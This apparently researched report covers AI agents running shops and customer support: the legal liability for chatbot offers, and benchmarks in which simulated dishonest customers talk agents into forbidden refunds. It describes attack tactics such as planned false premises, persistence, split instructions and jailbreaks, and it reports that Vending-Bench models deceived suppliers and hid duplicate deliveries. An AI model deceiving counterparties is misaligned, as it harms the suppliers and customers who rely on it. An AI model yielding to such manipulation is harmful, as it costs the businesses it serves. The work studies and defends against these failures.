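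An Andon Labs employee said Mona lost track of earlier orders because the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

These businesses show that an AI shopkeeper can lose money even without dishonest customers. They are weak evidence that the public won't exploit one, because a shop that sells 800 products in four months has few customers, and someone who wants to abuse a refund policy can take more from a large online retailer.

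### Newer models in simulation

The models that gave away the most money date from 2025, and later ones are much better at running a simulated business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each started with $500 and a vending machine, and had one simulated year to make as much money as possible. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 over six attempts, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

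All three models deceived their suppliers, much as dishonest customers deceive shops. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate deliveries.

Claudius lost money by being too generous, but harder bargaining might not solve the problem. An agent that is willing to cheat a supplier may still fail to recognise a customer who is cheating it, and the same willingness could lead it to refuse refunds that it owes. An agent with both faults could still make a high profit in a simulation, particularly if the simulated customers don't argue, plead or invent stories as the office workers did.

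### Whether the testers count as customers

One objection to the office and newsroom trials is that most of the customers were playing. Anthropic admits that its employees are "not entirely typical customers" and says that they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Each of Andon Labs' sites usually had several such attempts a day. The company acknowledges that this makes the trials less realistic, but considers it worthwhile because it exposes more problems.

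The trials are a poor guide to how often customers try to exploit AI shopkeepers. Ordinary shoppers rarely ask a snack machine for a Cybertruck, and most have no interest in seeing it fail. The trials also don't provide an attack success rate, because neither company published how many attempts there were and how many failed. Reports are more likely to include an agent's memorable failures than its routine refusals.

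In other ways, though, real customers could be worse. Anthropic's employees stopped pressing for discounts when the novelty wore off, but someone who makes money from false refunds has a reason to continue. The testers were bolder than most shoppers because they risked nothing, but an online customer may risk little more than a refusal, and people who would rather not make the claim themselves can already pay a refund service to do it.

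The sender's motive also doesn't change how the agent handles a message. If a polite request for a discount works when an employee makes it for fun, it should work for a customer who means it. The first-phase discounts are the most relevant result for ordinary shops, because customers normally ask for lower prices. The onion contract is a much weaker guide to what a clothing retailer should expect.

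Rare abuse can still ruin a shop if nothing limits the size of a single loss. Suppose a shop makes $1 of profit on each order and only one customer in 10,000 talks the agent into $49,000 of credit. If supplying the goods costs the shop $24,500, it loses more than twice the roughly $10,000 it earned from everyone else. With a $20 limit on credit, the shop would lose at most $20 to that customer.

How far these results apply to an AI support agent depends on its tools. An agent that can only refund a recorded purchase cannot sell a laptop for $5 or invent $50,000 of credit. Customers can still talk it into refunding purchases that don't qualify, much as Claudius and its supervisor granted refunds in place of discounts.

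## When a chatbot's offer binds the shop

An AI agent can cost a shop money by acting or by making promises. If it wrongly issues a $200 refund, the money is usually gone, since few shops pursue customers to recover it. If it only promises the refund, the shop keeps the $200 unless the customer convinces the shop or a court that the promise counts, or the shop pays because of bad publicity.

### Three disputed offers

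In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, got its chatbot to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally sold for more than $76,000, for $1. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, the chatbot ran on ChatGPT and called the deal a legally binding offer. Gizmodo reported that the user had told it to do so. The dealership refused to honour the deal and shut the chatbot down after the story drew many imitators, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. No court decided whether the dealership could refuse.

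Jake Moffatt, by contrast, asked a chatbot an ordinary question and believed the answer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and applied within days. Air Canada refused the reduction but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

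The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

The third case comes from the owner of a small British business, who posted anonymously on a Reddit legal advice forum on 6 February 2026. Hinojosa recounts the post in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then keep raising it. The discount began at 25%, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology news site, and ended at 80%. The chatbot then produced a discount code. When the checkout rejected the code, the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed it into the order's comments.

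The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. The customer threatened to sue, but Hinojosa mentions no lawsuit. The only source for the story is the owner. If it is accurate, the customer was steering the chatbot, though less openly than the Tahoe buyer. The chatbot had no authority to issue discounts, so although it appeared to issue one, it had only written out a code.

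### The legal tests

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts in the United States, England and most of Canada ask how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the words, whatever the shop privately intended. A reasonable person would not think a dealership meant to sell a Tahoe for $1, especially after dictating the chatbot's reply, but could much more easily believe an offer of 15% off a coat.

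The customer must also give something in return, usually the price. A customer whom a chatbot promises a $50 credit as an apology for a late parcel has normally given nothing for it. The promise may therefore not be an enforceable contract, unless the customer agreed to drop a genuine claim. The same would be true of many goodwill payments that AI support agents promise.

A shop can also argue that the chatbot had no authority to make the offer. Actual authority is what the shop allowed the chatbot to do. Apparent authority is what the shop's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe the shop had allowed, and it can bind the shop even to a deal the shop had forbidden. Hinojosa argues that a chatbot with the shop's branding and an official customer-service role creates this belief. But apparent authority doesn't protect customers who know, or have good reason to suspect, that the chatbot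 is exceeding its actual authority.

Lawyers can dispute whether software is an agent, since the law of agency developed around people. Rivers did not need to settle this. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, a view under which the business itself made the statement.

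Moffatt won without proving that Air Canada had broken a contract. The claim was for negligent misstatement, which Canadian lawyers call negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to prove that:

- the business owed them a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it was careless in making the statement;
- they reasonably relied on it; and
- they lost money as a result.

Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another.

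The two kinds of claim can be worth very different amounts. Damages for negligent misstatement put customers where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract give them the value of the promised deal. The British customer got the deposit back, so they had lost little more than an hour. If the full price of the goods was £8,000, a contract claim could have been worth £6,400.

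Finally, a buyer who knows an offer is a mistake cannot hold the seller to it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, which cut the price to about a third. The buyer knew the trade and must have noticed, so the court refused to enforce the deal. American courts can also release a seller when the buyer only had reason to know of the mistake. English law is less clear on that point.

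This rule fits a price with a missing zero better than a discount that a customer talked a chatbot into. A clerk who grants 30% off after a long argument has made a bad decision, and the shop can't cancel the sale just because it regrets the discount. The shop's stronger argument against the British customer is that no reasonable person would think the chatbot had authority to give 80% off. If a court instead treated the chatbot's words as the shop's own, the shop could argue that nobody there had meant to offer such a discount and that the customer knew it.

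### From misled customers to manipulators

| Test | Customer whom the chatbot misled | Customer who engineered the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Offer and acceptance | Met if the terms were clear and believable | Doubtful if the customer dictated the reply or the price was absurd |
| Apparent authority | Likely, because the shop presented the chatbot as customer service | Unlikely if the customer had reason to doubt its powers |
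| Negligent misstatement | Likely if the customer relied on it and lost money | Unlikely, because the customer didn't reasonably rely on it |
| Known mistake | Helps the shop only if the customer noticed the error or it was obvious | Helps the shop if the customer knew that it never meant to make the offer |

A wrong figure can be believable. In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, offered Zach Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his used car. He didn't know that Quinn was a chatbot, according to The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3*. An employee later withdrew the offer. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that the chatbot had confused the purchase price with the amount Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, so the dispute never went to court. If it had, the dealership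 would have struggled to prove that Giacomelli knew about the error.

Ordinary haggling is harder to classify. China Media Group (2026), the state broadcaster, describes a man who let a resale platform's AI agent handle the sale of his sound card. When a buyer bargained, the agent cut the price from the listed 1,000 yuan to 400 yuan. The man noticed and closed the order. If the buyer only asked for a lower price, they had a reasonable case for keeping the deal, since second-hand goods often sell well below the asking price. Many of the customers who got discounts in Project Vend also got them just by asking.

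A court would therefore look for evidence of what the customer knew, and a chat leaves a written record. False claims, instructions to the chatbot about how to reply and an hour of repeated pressure would all help the shop's case. The rejected code is probably the most damaging fact for the British customer's case, because the checkout refused the discount before the customer placed the order. If a customer lied to get an offer, for example by inventing a competitor's price, the shop can usually cancel the sale for misrepresentation even if the offer was otherwise binding.

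### Rulings and guidance

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent. The legal authority for this is uneven and mostly concerns customers who were misled.

**Canada.** *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind courts. Hedley (2024) told fellow legal academics in an email that it was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The decision also contains two C$10 arithmetic errors, which left Moffatt C$20 short. The result is hardly radical, though, and Sookman (2024), in a commentary on the case, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

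**United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It also doesn't discuss customers who manipulate an agent. The comparison with employees may help shops in such cases, since a customer who knows that a clerk lacks the authority to make a promise usually can't rely on it.

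A January 2026 ruling in China seems to point the other way. A man named Liang asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. Sixth Tone reported that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding statement of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

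A shop would be unwise to rely on this ruling. Liang was using a general-purpose app that its developer had not deployed to quote prices or settle complaints, whereas a shop chooses its support agent for that work. The China Consumers Association considers AI output part of the service a business provides, according to CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026). In one complaint, a man paid a deposit on a used car after an AI agent told him that the price included the transfer fee, and a salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan.

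China also introduced a national standard for AI customer service on 1 September 2026. Wu Yansong, who helped draft it, told China Media Group that businesses can't refuse to keep a promise simply because an AI agent made it. The standard is voluntary, but Wu told the Chinese newspaper *Legal Daily* (2026) that regulators could use it as evidence of poor service, and courts could use it as evidence of normal industry practice.

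**United States.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices and has made clear that this includes those involving AI, according to the law firm Revision Legal. The firm's example is a 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its AI service as a substitute for a lawyer. That case concerned a company's own advertising, so it offers little guidance on a discount that a chatbot made up. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older model law that nearly every state has adopted, is more relevant. It allows a person and an automated system to form a contract, so a seller can't escape a contract just by showing that no employee reviewed it.

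PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, California businesses will also have to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. Customers will find it easier to ask an employee about a doubtful offer, but the requirement doesn't settle who pays for a chatbot's error.

**European Union.** Transparency duties under Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026). They include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which Giacomelli did not know. Whether the shop must honour the system's offer depends mainly on each country's contract law.

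### What disclaimers achieve

A general warning that the chatbot may make mistakes gives a shop little protection, because the shop has invited customers to ask about its prices and rules, and they can't tell which answers are wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the airline lost even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. In an email thread about the case that includes Daly (2024), another participant doubted whether such terms would have held up against a consumer anyway. British law applies a fairness test to terms and notices aimed at consumers, so a shop there can't rely on a notice alone to disclaim its chatbot's answers.

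A specific notice is more useful. If customers are told in the chat window that the assistant cannot change prices and that discounts are valid only when the checkout accepts them, they can hardly claim to believe otherwise. This would have made the British owner's position much clearer. It would not have helped Air Canada, because Moffatt was asking about a policy and had no reason to think the chatbot couldn't explain it.

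Hinojosa would give boilerplate disclaimers no effect, because otherwise a business could replace its staff with an unreliable chatbot and leave customers to deal with its errors. That is right for general warnings, but a short, prominent notice limiting what the chatbot can agree to is different because customers can act on it before they order.

### Whether shops should pay when the customer pushed

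Some of the arguments for holding shops liable still apply when the customer pushed for the offer. The shop chose the chatbot, can test it and can limit what it offers. It also keeps what it saves on staff. One Chinese vendor told China Media Group that its AI agent costs 10,000 yuan a year, while a human agent costs at least 3,000 yuan a month. If shops could escape any promise by showing that the customer had pressed for it, they would use this excuse against honest customers who kept complaining. Hinojosa argues that liability would encourage better chatbots and proper human review, in answer to the objection that it would discourage innovation.

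These arguments are strong for misled customers and for hagglers, but weak for someone who knows that the offer is unauthorised. That customer can avoid the problem by not ordering. Enforcing such offers would also reward people who copy the trick. Many people tried the Watsonville chatbot once the story spread, and if its promises had been binding, each successful attempt could have cost the dealership about $76,000. A small shop could close before it could fix the fault. Hinojosa, who wants businesses to take responsibility for their chatbots, concedes that the British customer's conduct made that case more straightforward.

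A fair compromise would make the shop honour a believable offer unless it can prove that the customer knew, or plainly should have known, that the chatbot had no authority to make it. The shop has the full transcript, so it can prove this more easily than the customer can disprove it. Under this rule, BMW Toronto would have to pay, but the British owner could still cancel the order and return the deposit. A customer who got 25% off by politely asking twice would keep the discount.

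## Tests of AI support agents against self-interested customers

Researchers measure how easily customers can talk an AI support agent into a forbidden refund by having a second language model play the customer. They count failed attempts, which the accounts of the office and newsroom trials of AI shopkeepers do not, so the tests can show how often customers succeed.

### How the tests work

A typical test has five parts:

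1. **A written policy** tells the agent what it may do, such as which orders it can cancel.
2. **A simulated database** holds invented customers, orders and payments.
3. **Tools** let the agent look up these records and change them.
4. **A simulated customer** has a goal and some facts, and writes each message in response to the agent's last one.
5. **A scoring rule** compares the database at the end with the state it should be in.

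If a simulated customer asks for a refund on a lamp after the deadline, the score depends mainly on whether the agent records a refund. An agent that explains the deadline correctly but issues the refund anyway fails.

Several of these tests build on τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). An agent passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

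τ-bench was an important step, but it assumes a customer with no strategy. The simulated customer may ask for something the rules forbid, but doesn't plan how to get it. Scoring against a single correct outcome also causes problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring. In one airline task from the successor test, τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the policy to reach a valid result that the designers had not intended, as Borkakoty and colleagues report.

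Tests with dishonest customers often measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the tester gets the agent to do something the policy forbids. If the agent gets confused and does nothing, it has served the customer badly, but the attack still counts as failed.

A refused customer can try again, so some researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If they run a task *n* times and the attack works in *c* of those runs, then:

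pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an attack works in two out of four runs, pass@1 is 50%. Only one of the six possible pairs of runs contains both failures, so pass@2 is five-sixths, or about 83%.

### Customers who plan around the rules

In June 2025, a team at IBM adapted τ-bench to test agents against dishonest customers. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, an attacking system that reads the agent's policy, picks out the rules that matter for a request and plans the conversation around them. The team's test set, τ-break, has 20 airline tasks and 30 retail tasks. They ran each task four times.

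The table shows how often CRAFT succeeded when GPT-4o played the customer:

| Agent | Airline, one attempt | Airline, within four | Retail, one attempt | Retail, within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67.5% | 90.0% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.8% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

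All five models date from 2024, so the success rates are out of date, but the comparison between kinds of attack is still useful. Against GPT-4o on the airline tasks, a customer with no strategy succeeded 42.5% of the time. The rate was 50% with emotional pressure, 35% with a well-known jailbreak (a text meant to make a model abandon its rules), and 70% with CRAFT.

Most of CRAFT's advantage came from planning a false premise that fitted the rules. Without that part of the system, its success rate fell to about 47%. Leaving out disqualifying facts and persisting after a refusal also helped. Dishonest customers already do all of this with human clerks. CRAFT could read the whole policy, which is realistic for published return rules but less so for the shop's private limits on goodwill payments.

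Repeated attempts helped customers less than the 70% failure rate might suggest. If GPT-4o had a 70% chance of failing each attempt at every airline task, it would fail 99% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. It actually failed 85% of them at least once, and resisted every attempt on the other three of the 20 tasks. It seems to have applied some rules reliably and others hardly at all.

### Why the airline and retail results differ

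The retail figures measure a different kind of failure, so they are less reassuring for shops than they look. To create the airline tasks, the researchers ran an agent without a policy, looked for actions that the rules would have forbidden, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and checked them by hand. To refuse such a request, the agent has to work out how the rules apply, and a customer's false claim can change its conclusion.

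Most of τ-bench's retail requests were legitimate, so the researchers added a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before acting on an account. The verification tool always rejects the token. An attack therefore succeeds only if the agent skips the check or ignores the result.

This is closer to a test of account theft than of policy abuse, because a customer who returns a worn dress uses their own account and would pass an identity check. Although they involve flights, the airline tasks are a better guide to what happens when that customer invents an excuse for a late return.

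The retail results suggest that a plain "no" from a tool is easier for a model to follow than a rule that needs interpretation. But the tool did not block the next step, so Qwen2.5 went ahead anyway in almost a third of attempts.

### Reminding the agent of its rules

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences that changed only the text the agent received. One told it to put the policy above the customer's requests. Another repeated the full policy before each reply, and the last repeated only the rules relevant to the request. Averaged over the five models, CRAFT's success rates on the airline tasks were:

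| Defence | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 85% |
| Policy ranked above requests | 64.0% | 84% |
| Full policy repeated | 56.8% | 79% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 51.5% | 76% |

Ranking the policy above the customer's requests made little difference. Repeating the relevant rules worked best, but its advantage fell from 16 percentage points on one attempt to 9 within four attempts. The advantage did not shrink against the plain customer, so the reminders lost value mainly against customers who both planned and persisted.

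Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. When the relevant rules were repeated, GPT-4o's failure rate within four attempts fell from 85% to 55%, while Llama 3.3's stayed at 90%. DeepSeek-V3's rate appeared to rise from 70% to 85%, but the paper's main results also list 85% for that model without a defense. There were only 20 tasks, so a 15-point difference amounts to three tasks.

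A shop that uses such reminders should therefore limit repeated attempts as well, for example by showing the agent any earlier refusals.

### Models from 2026

Newer models do better but still fail often. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents for a simulated retailer with 33 tools. In the results published in November, GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer. It could not see the policy, so it had to find out what the agent would refuse by talking to it, and it changed its approach after each reply.

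The test has 17 scenarios. Eleven concern refunds, credits, prices or claims, including expired return deadlines, final-sale goods and missing items. The other six involve things like account access and private records. The researchers made nine versions of each scenario by changing names, orders and amounts, so the 153 attacks are less varied than 153 separate scenarios would be.

| Agent | Customer without planned tactics | Customer with planned tactics | Planned tactics after an unrelated honest request |
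|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

These are failure rates, which can be higher than attack success rates. In many scenarios, a customer who has failed to get the forbidden remedy then asks for one that the rules allow, and the agent must grant it to pass. An agent that has become suspicious and refuses everything therefore fails, although the shop has lost no money to fraud. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of attacks that worked could be well below 28%.

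Counting unnecessary refusals is sensible because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by never helping anyone. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also paired each attack with similar honest requests and scaled the credit for refusing the attack by the agent's success on those requests. An agent that refused nine out of ten attacks but completed only half of the matching honest requests would score 45%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 66%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 60% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 57%.

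### How an honest request changes the result

Every model failed more often, by an average of 17 percentage points, when the customer had already completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. That task gave the customer no new authority, so it should not have affected the model's later decision.

To test whether conversation length alone caused the failures, the researchers compared these conversations with attacks of similar length that had no honest task, using Mistral-Large-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate was 40% without the honest task and 57% with it. Sending the full policy again before the attack did not help. The combined failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash was about 50% without this reminder and 51% with it.

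The researchers attribute the increase to trust built up by the honest task. That is plausible, but the test measures only what the agents did, so it can't show why. Whatever the cause, a shop can make the agent check each remedy separately, but it can't treat an earlier honest request as a warning sign, since ordinary customers often raise several matters at once.

### False disputes at a bank

Banks face a similar problem when customers dispute payments they really made. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested four models on 107 attacks against a simulated bank. The models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attacks safely, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best.

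The most relevant tasks involved disputes or reimbursement claims that the customer's own account records contradicted. Together, the four models handled only 16 of 36 such attempts safely, compared with 27 of 36 attempts at prompt injection, which uses text disguised as an instruction to the model. Ordinary false claims were apparently harder to resist than crude attempts to take control of the agent.

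In the main test, the agents received the relevant policy documents automatically. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among 698 documents, its safe share fell from 64.5% to 51%. A support agent for a retailer with a long policy manual could have the same difficulty.

These results are preliminary. Pai and Xian tested only nine tasks for each kind of fraud and ran each task only once. An AI judge graded the conversations without a separate check of the tool calls, so it could have missed an unsafe action that the agent didn't mention. Pai and Xian also work for a company that sells tools for AI agents.

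### Promises in a first reply

An agent without tools can still promise a refund. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested this with 100 scripted messages across ten service domains. Five models each replied once to every message, with no further exchange.

The airline agents failed in about 56% of cases and the hotel agents in 28%. The rate was roughly 13% to 17% for the shopping hotline, bank and car dealer, and only about 2% to 6% for the second-hand marketplace, healthcare portal and housing service. There were also large differences between models:

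| Model | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so a shop should retest its agent after upgrading the model. Messages that split an instruction into harmless-looking parts worked best, with an estimated success rate of 26%. Direct attempts to cancel the agent's instructions worked least often, at 10%.

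The airline figure is weaker evidence about airlines than it appears. With 100 messages spread over ten domains, each domain's result depends on a few scripts, and some may have been more persuasive than others. The airline agent was also instructed to follow company policy without being given the policy. An agent that agrees to waive a fee under those conditions has been too generous, but it hasn't ignored a rule it was given. Some messages in other domains asked for private records, which is a different problem from policy abuse.

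The definition of failure is also broad, and includes replies in which the agent agreed to help but admitted that it lacked the authority or access to do so. Such a reply may cost the shop nothing, particularly if the customer reads the admission.

Two of the five models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored the replies. They ranked the kinds of attack in nearly the same order, but that doesn't show that the rankings were right. Zhang recommends checking scores from AI judges against a sample that humans have reviewed. Claude Opus 4.1 failed to return usable scores for some disguised messages. The paper says in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand, and in another that the main analysis left them out.

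### Rules with more than one reading

In the tests described so far, the correct answer to the customer's main request is usually a refusal. Many return requests are less clear. DRIP-R, by Borkakoty and colleagues, covers these with cases based on unclear passages in Amazon's return policy. It combines 40 return cases with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios.

All four models chose the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%. A single model's choice also often varied between runs. Two runs of GPT-4.1 on the same scenario agreed 69.5% of the time, while two runs of GPT-OSS-120B agreed only 28.6% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with the 4.2%, because requiring four models to agree is much stricter than requiring two runs to agree.

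A customer who is refused may therefore get a different decision by asking again, without making anything up. This isn't necessarily policy abuse, because more than one answer was defensible, but it favours people who keep trying over those who accept the first decision.

The customer's personality had little effect. Outcomes were slightly better for extraverted and anxious customers and slightly worse for agreeable ones, but the strongest of these links explained only about 1% of the variation. The agent's manner mattered more. Whichever model they ran on, agents told to be very helpful refused less often than those told to be direct. A shop that writes "be as helpful as possible" in a system prompt may therefore be unintentionally loosening its refund policy.

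When the researchers replaced each unclear passage with a definite rule, the agents' scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. The gain is modest, but rewriting a vague rule takes little work and also helps honest customers.

### Compensation before the facts

Complaints give the agent more discretion than returns do. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ServiceBench, which has 2,500 complaint scenarios based on public posts to companies. The agent sees the company's record and the customer's opening complaint, and has to learn the rest by asking.

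Many agents offered compensation before they had learned much:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer in first turn | 30.8% | 62.6% | 92.0% |
| First offer in second turn | 48.2% | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| First offer later | 9.2% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| No offer | 11.8% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of complaint known at first offer | 26% | 21% | 19% |

Early offers did not reliably satisfy customers. In the retail scenarios, GPT-4o mini offered on average 2.7 times as much as Llama 3.3, but customers accepted its resolution only 52% of the time, compared with 82% for Llama 3.3.

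The simulated complaints were all genuine, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would pay a customer who was lying. But an agent that offers money after hearing a fifth of the story has had little chance to notice a contradiction. Most models also offered more for more serious complaints, which is fair when the complaint is true but could reward a customer who exaggerates.

Ng and colleagues also found that very aggressive customers could push the agents into conceding too much, and that the agents often failed to ask passive customers the questions needed to solve the problem. Either fault could lead a shop to pay the wrong people.

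The researchers reduced the overspending by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of good complaint handling and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average goodwill offer fell by 48%, while the share of customers who accepted its resolution rose from 79% to 96%. Excessive generosity is therefore avoidable in these models. However, the scenarios included no company policy manuals or refund tools, so the study can't show whether the trained model would follow a particular shop's limits.

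### Simulated and real customers

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" that makes ordinary simulated customers unrealistically cooperative. Some models also refuse to play a dishonest customer. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard runs for this reason, and Pai and Xian chose GPT-5.4 Nano to play the caller because models with stronger safety training often refused.

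In other respects, simulated customers are tougher than most real ones. They don't get bored or embarrassed, and some have instructions to try a series of tactics before giving up. Few people would do that for a $12 mug, although a paid refund service might.

The tests can estimate how often dishonest requests succeed, but a shop also needs to know how many such requests its customers would make, which the tests don't measure. If 2% of 10,000 refund requests are dishonest and 28% of those succeed, the agent wrongly pays 56 refunds. If word spreads that the agent is easy to persuade and the dishonest share rises to 10%, it wrongly pays 280 at the same success rate.

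None of these tests sent the same dishonest requests to human clerks, so they don't show whether a 28% failure rate is better or worse than a human's. As a rough comparison, the bus drivers in Queensland gave free rides to nearly two-thirds of the people who asked.

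## Safeguards for AI agents that grant refunds and discounts

Even recent models sometimes give in to a determined customer, so a shop needs safeguards that still work after the customer has persuaded the agent. The shop can add them at five points: the agent's instructions, a check on each tool call, the refund tool itself, human approval and a later review.

### Instructions and fixed steps

Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, but they work only if the agent follows them. In IBM's airline tests, dishonest customers still succeeded about half the time, even when the agent got reminders of the relevant rules.

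*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested how agents handled a request to refund $1,200 to a business customer immediately. The amount was over the limit, so the agent should have passed the request to a person. In a set-up whose refund tool had no limit of its own, the agent issued the refund in 54 of 60 trials. In set-ups that divided the work among several agents, the agents often made the right choice, but nothing would have stopped the payment if they hadn't.

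A shop can also lead the agent through a fixed sequence of steps. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a test with 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications, and compared two ways of giving an agent the same procedure. One agent got the whole procedure in a single long prompt. The other got only the current step and its tools, while ordinary software read each tool's result and chose the next step. If the procedure requires a purchase check, the second agent doesn't have the refund tool until it has done the check.

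A conversation scored zero if the agent missed a tool call, added one or made them in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score was the share of details, such as order numbers, that the agent entered correctly. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Situation | One long prompt | Fixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works normally | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |
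| Average over the three domains | 0.564 | 0.717 |

The fixed steps made almost no difference to normal conversations. They helped when something was missing, because agents with the long prompt often carried on anyway. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with fixed steps, higher than GPT-4o with the long prompt.

All the models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may need less guidance. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses fixed steps in contact centres that handle more than 6,000 calls a day. But the simulated customers in their test followed an assigned path and had no reason to lie. Fixed steps can make an agent ask when a mug broke, but the agent still has to rely on the customer's answer.

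### Checking each action against the conversation

A shop can also check a tool call after the agent proposes it and before it runs. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a second language model that does this. Whenever the agent tries to change something, such as a booking, PolicyGuard reads the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that action. It then lets the call through, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. The agent can look up records without a check.

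PolicyGuard reads the conversation because the same tool call can be right or wrong depending on what came before it. For example, a booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to the booking. Of the 43 rules the researchers counted in the airline policy, 29 depended on the conversation or an earlier lookup.

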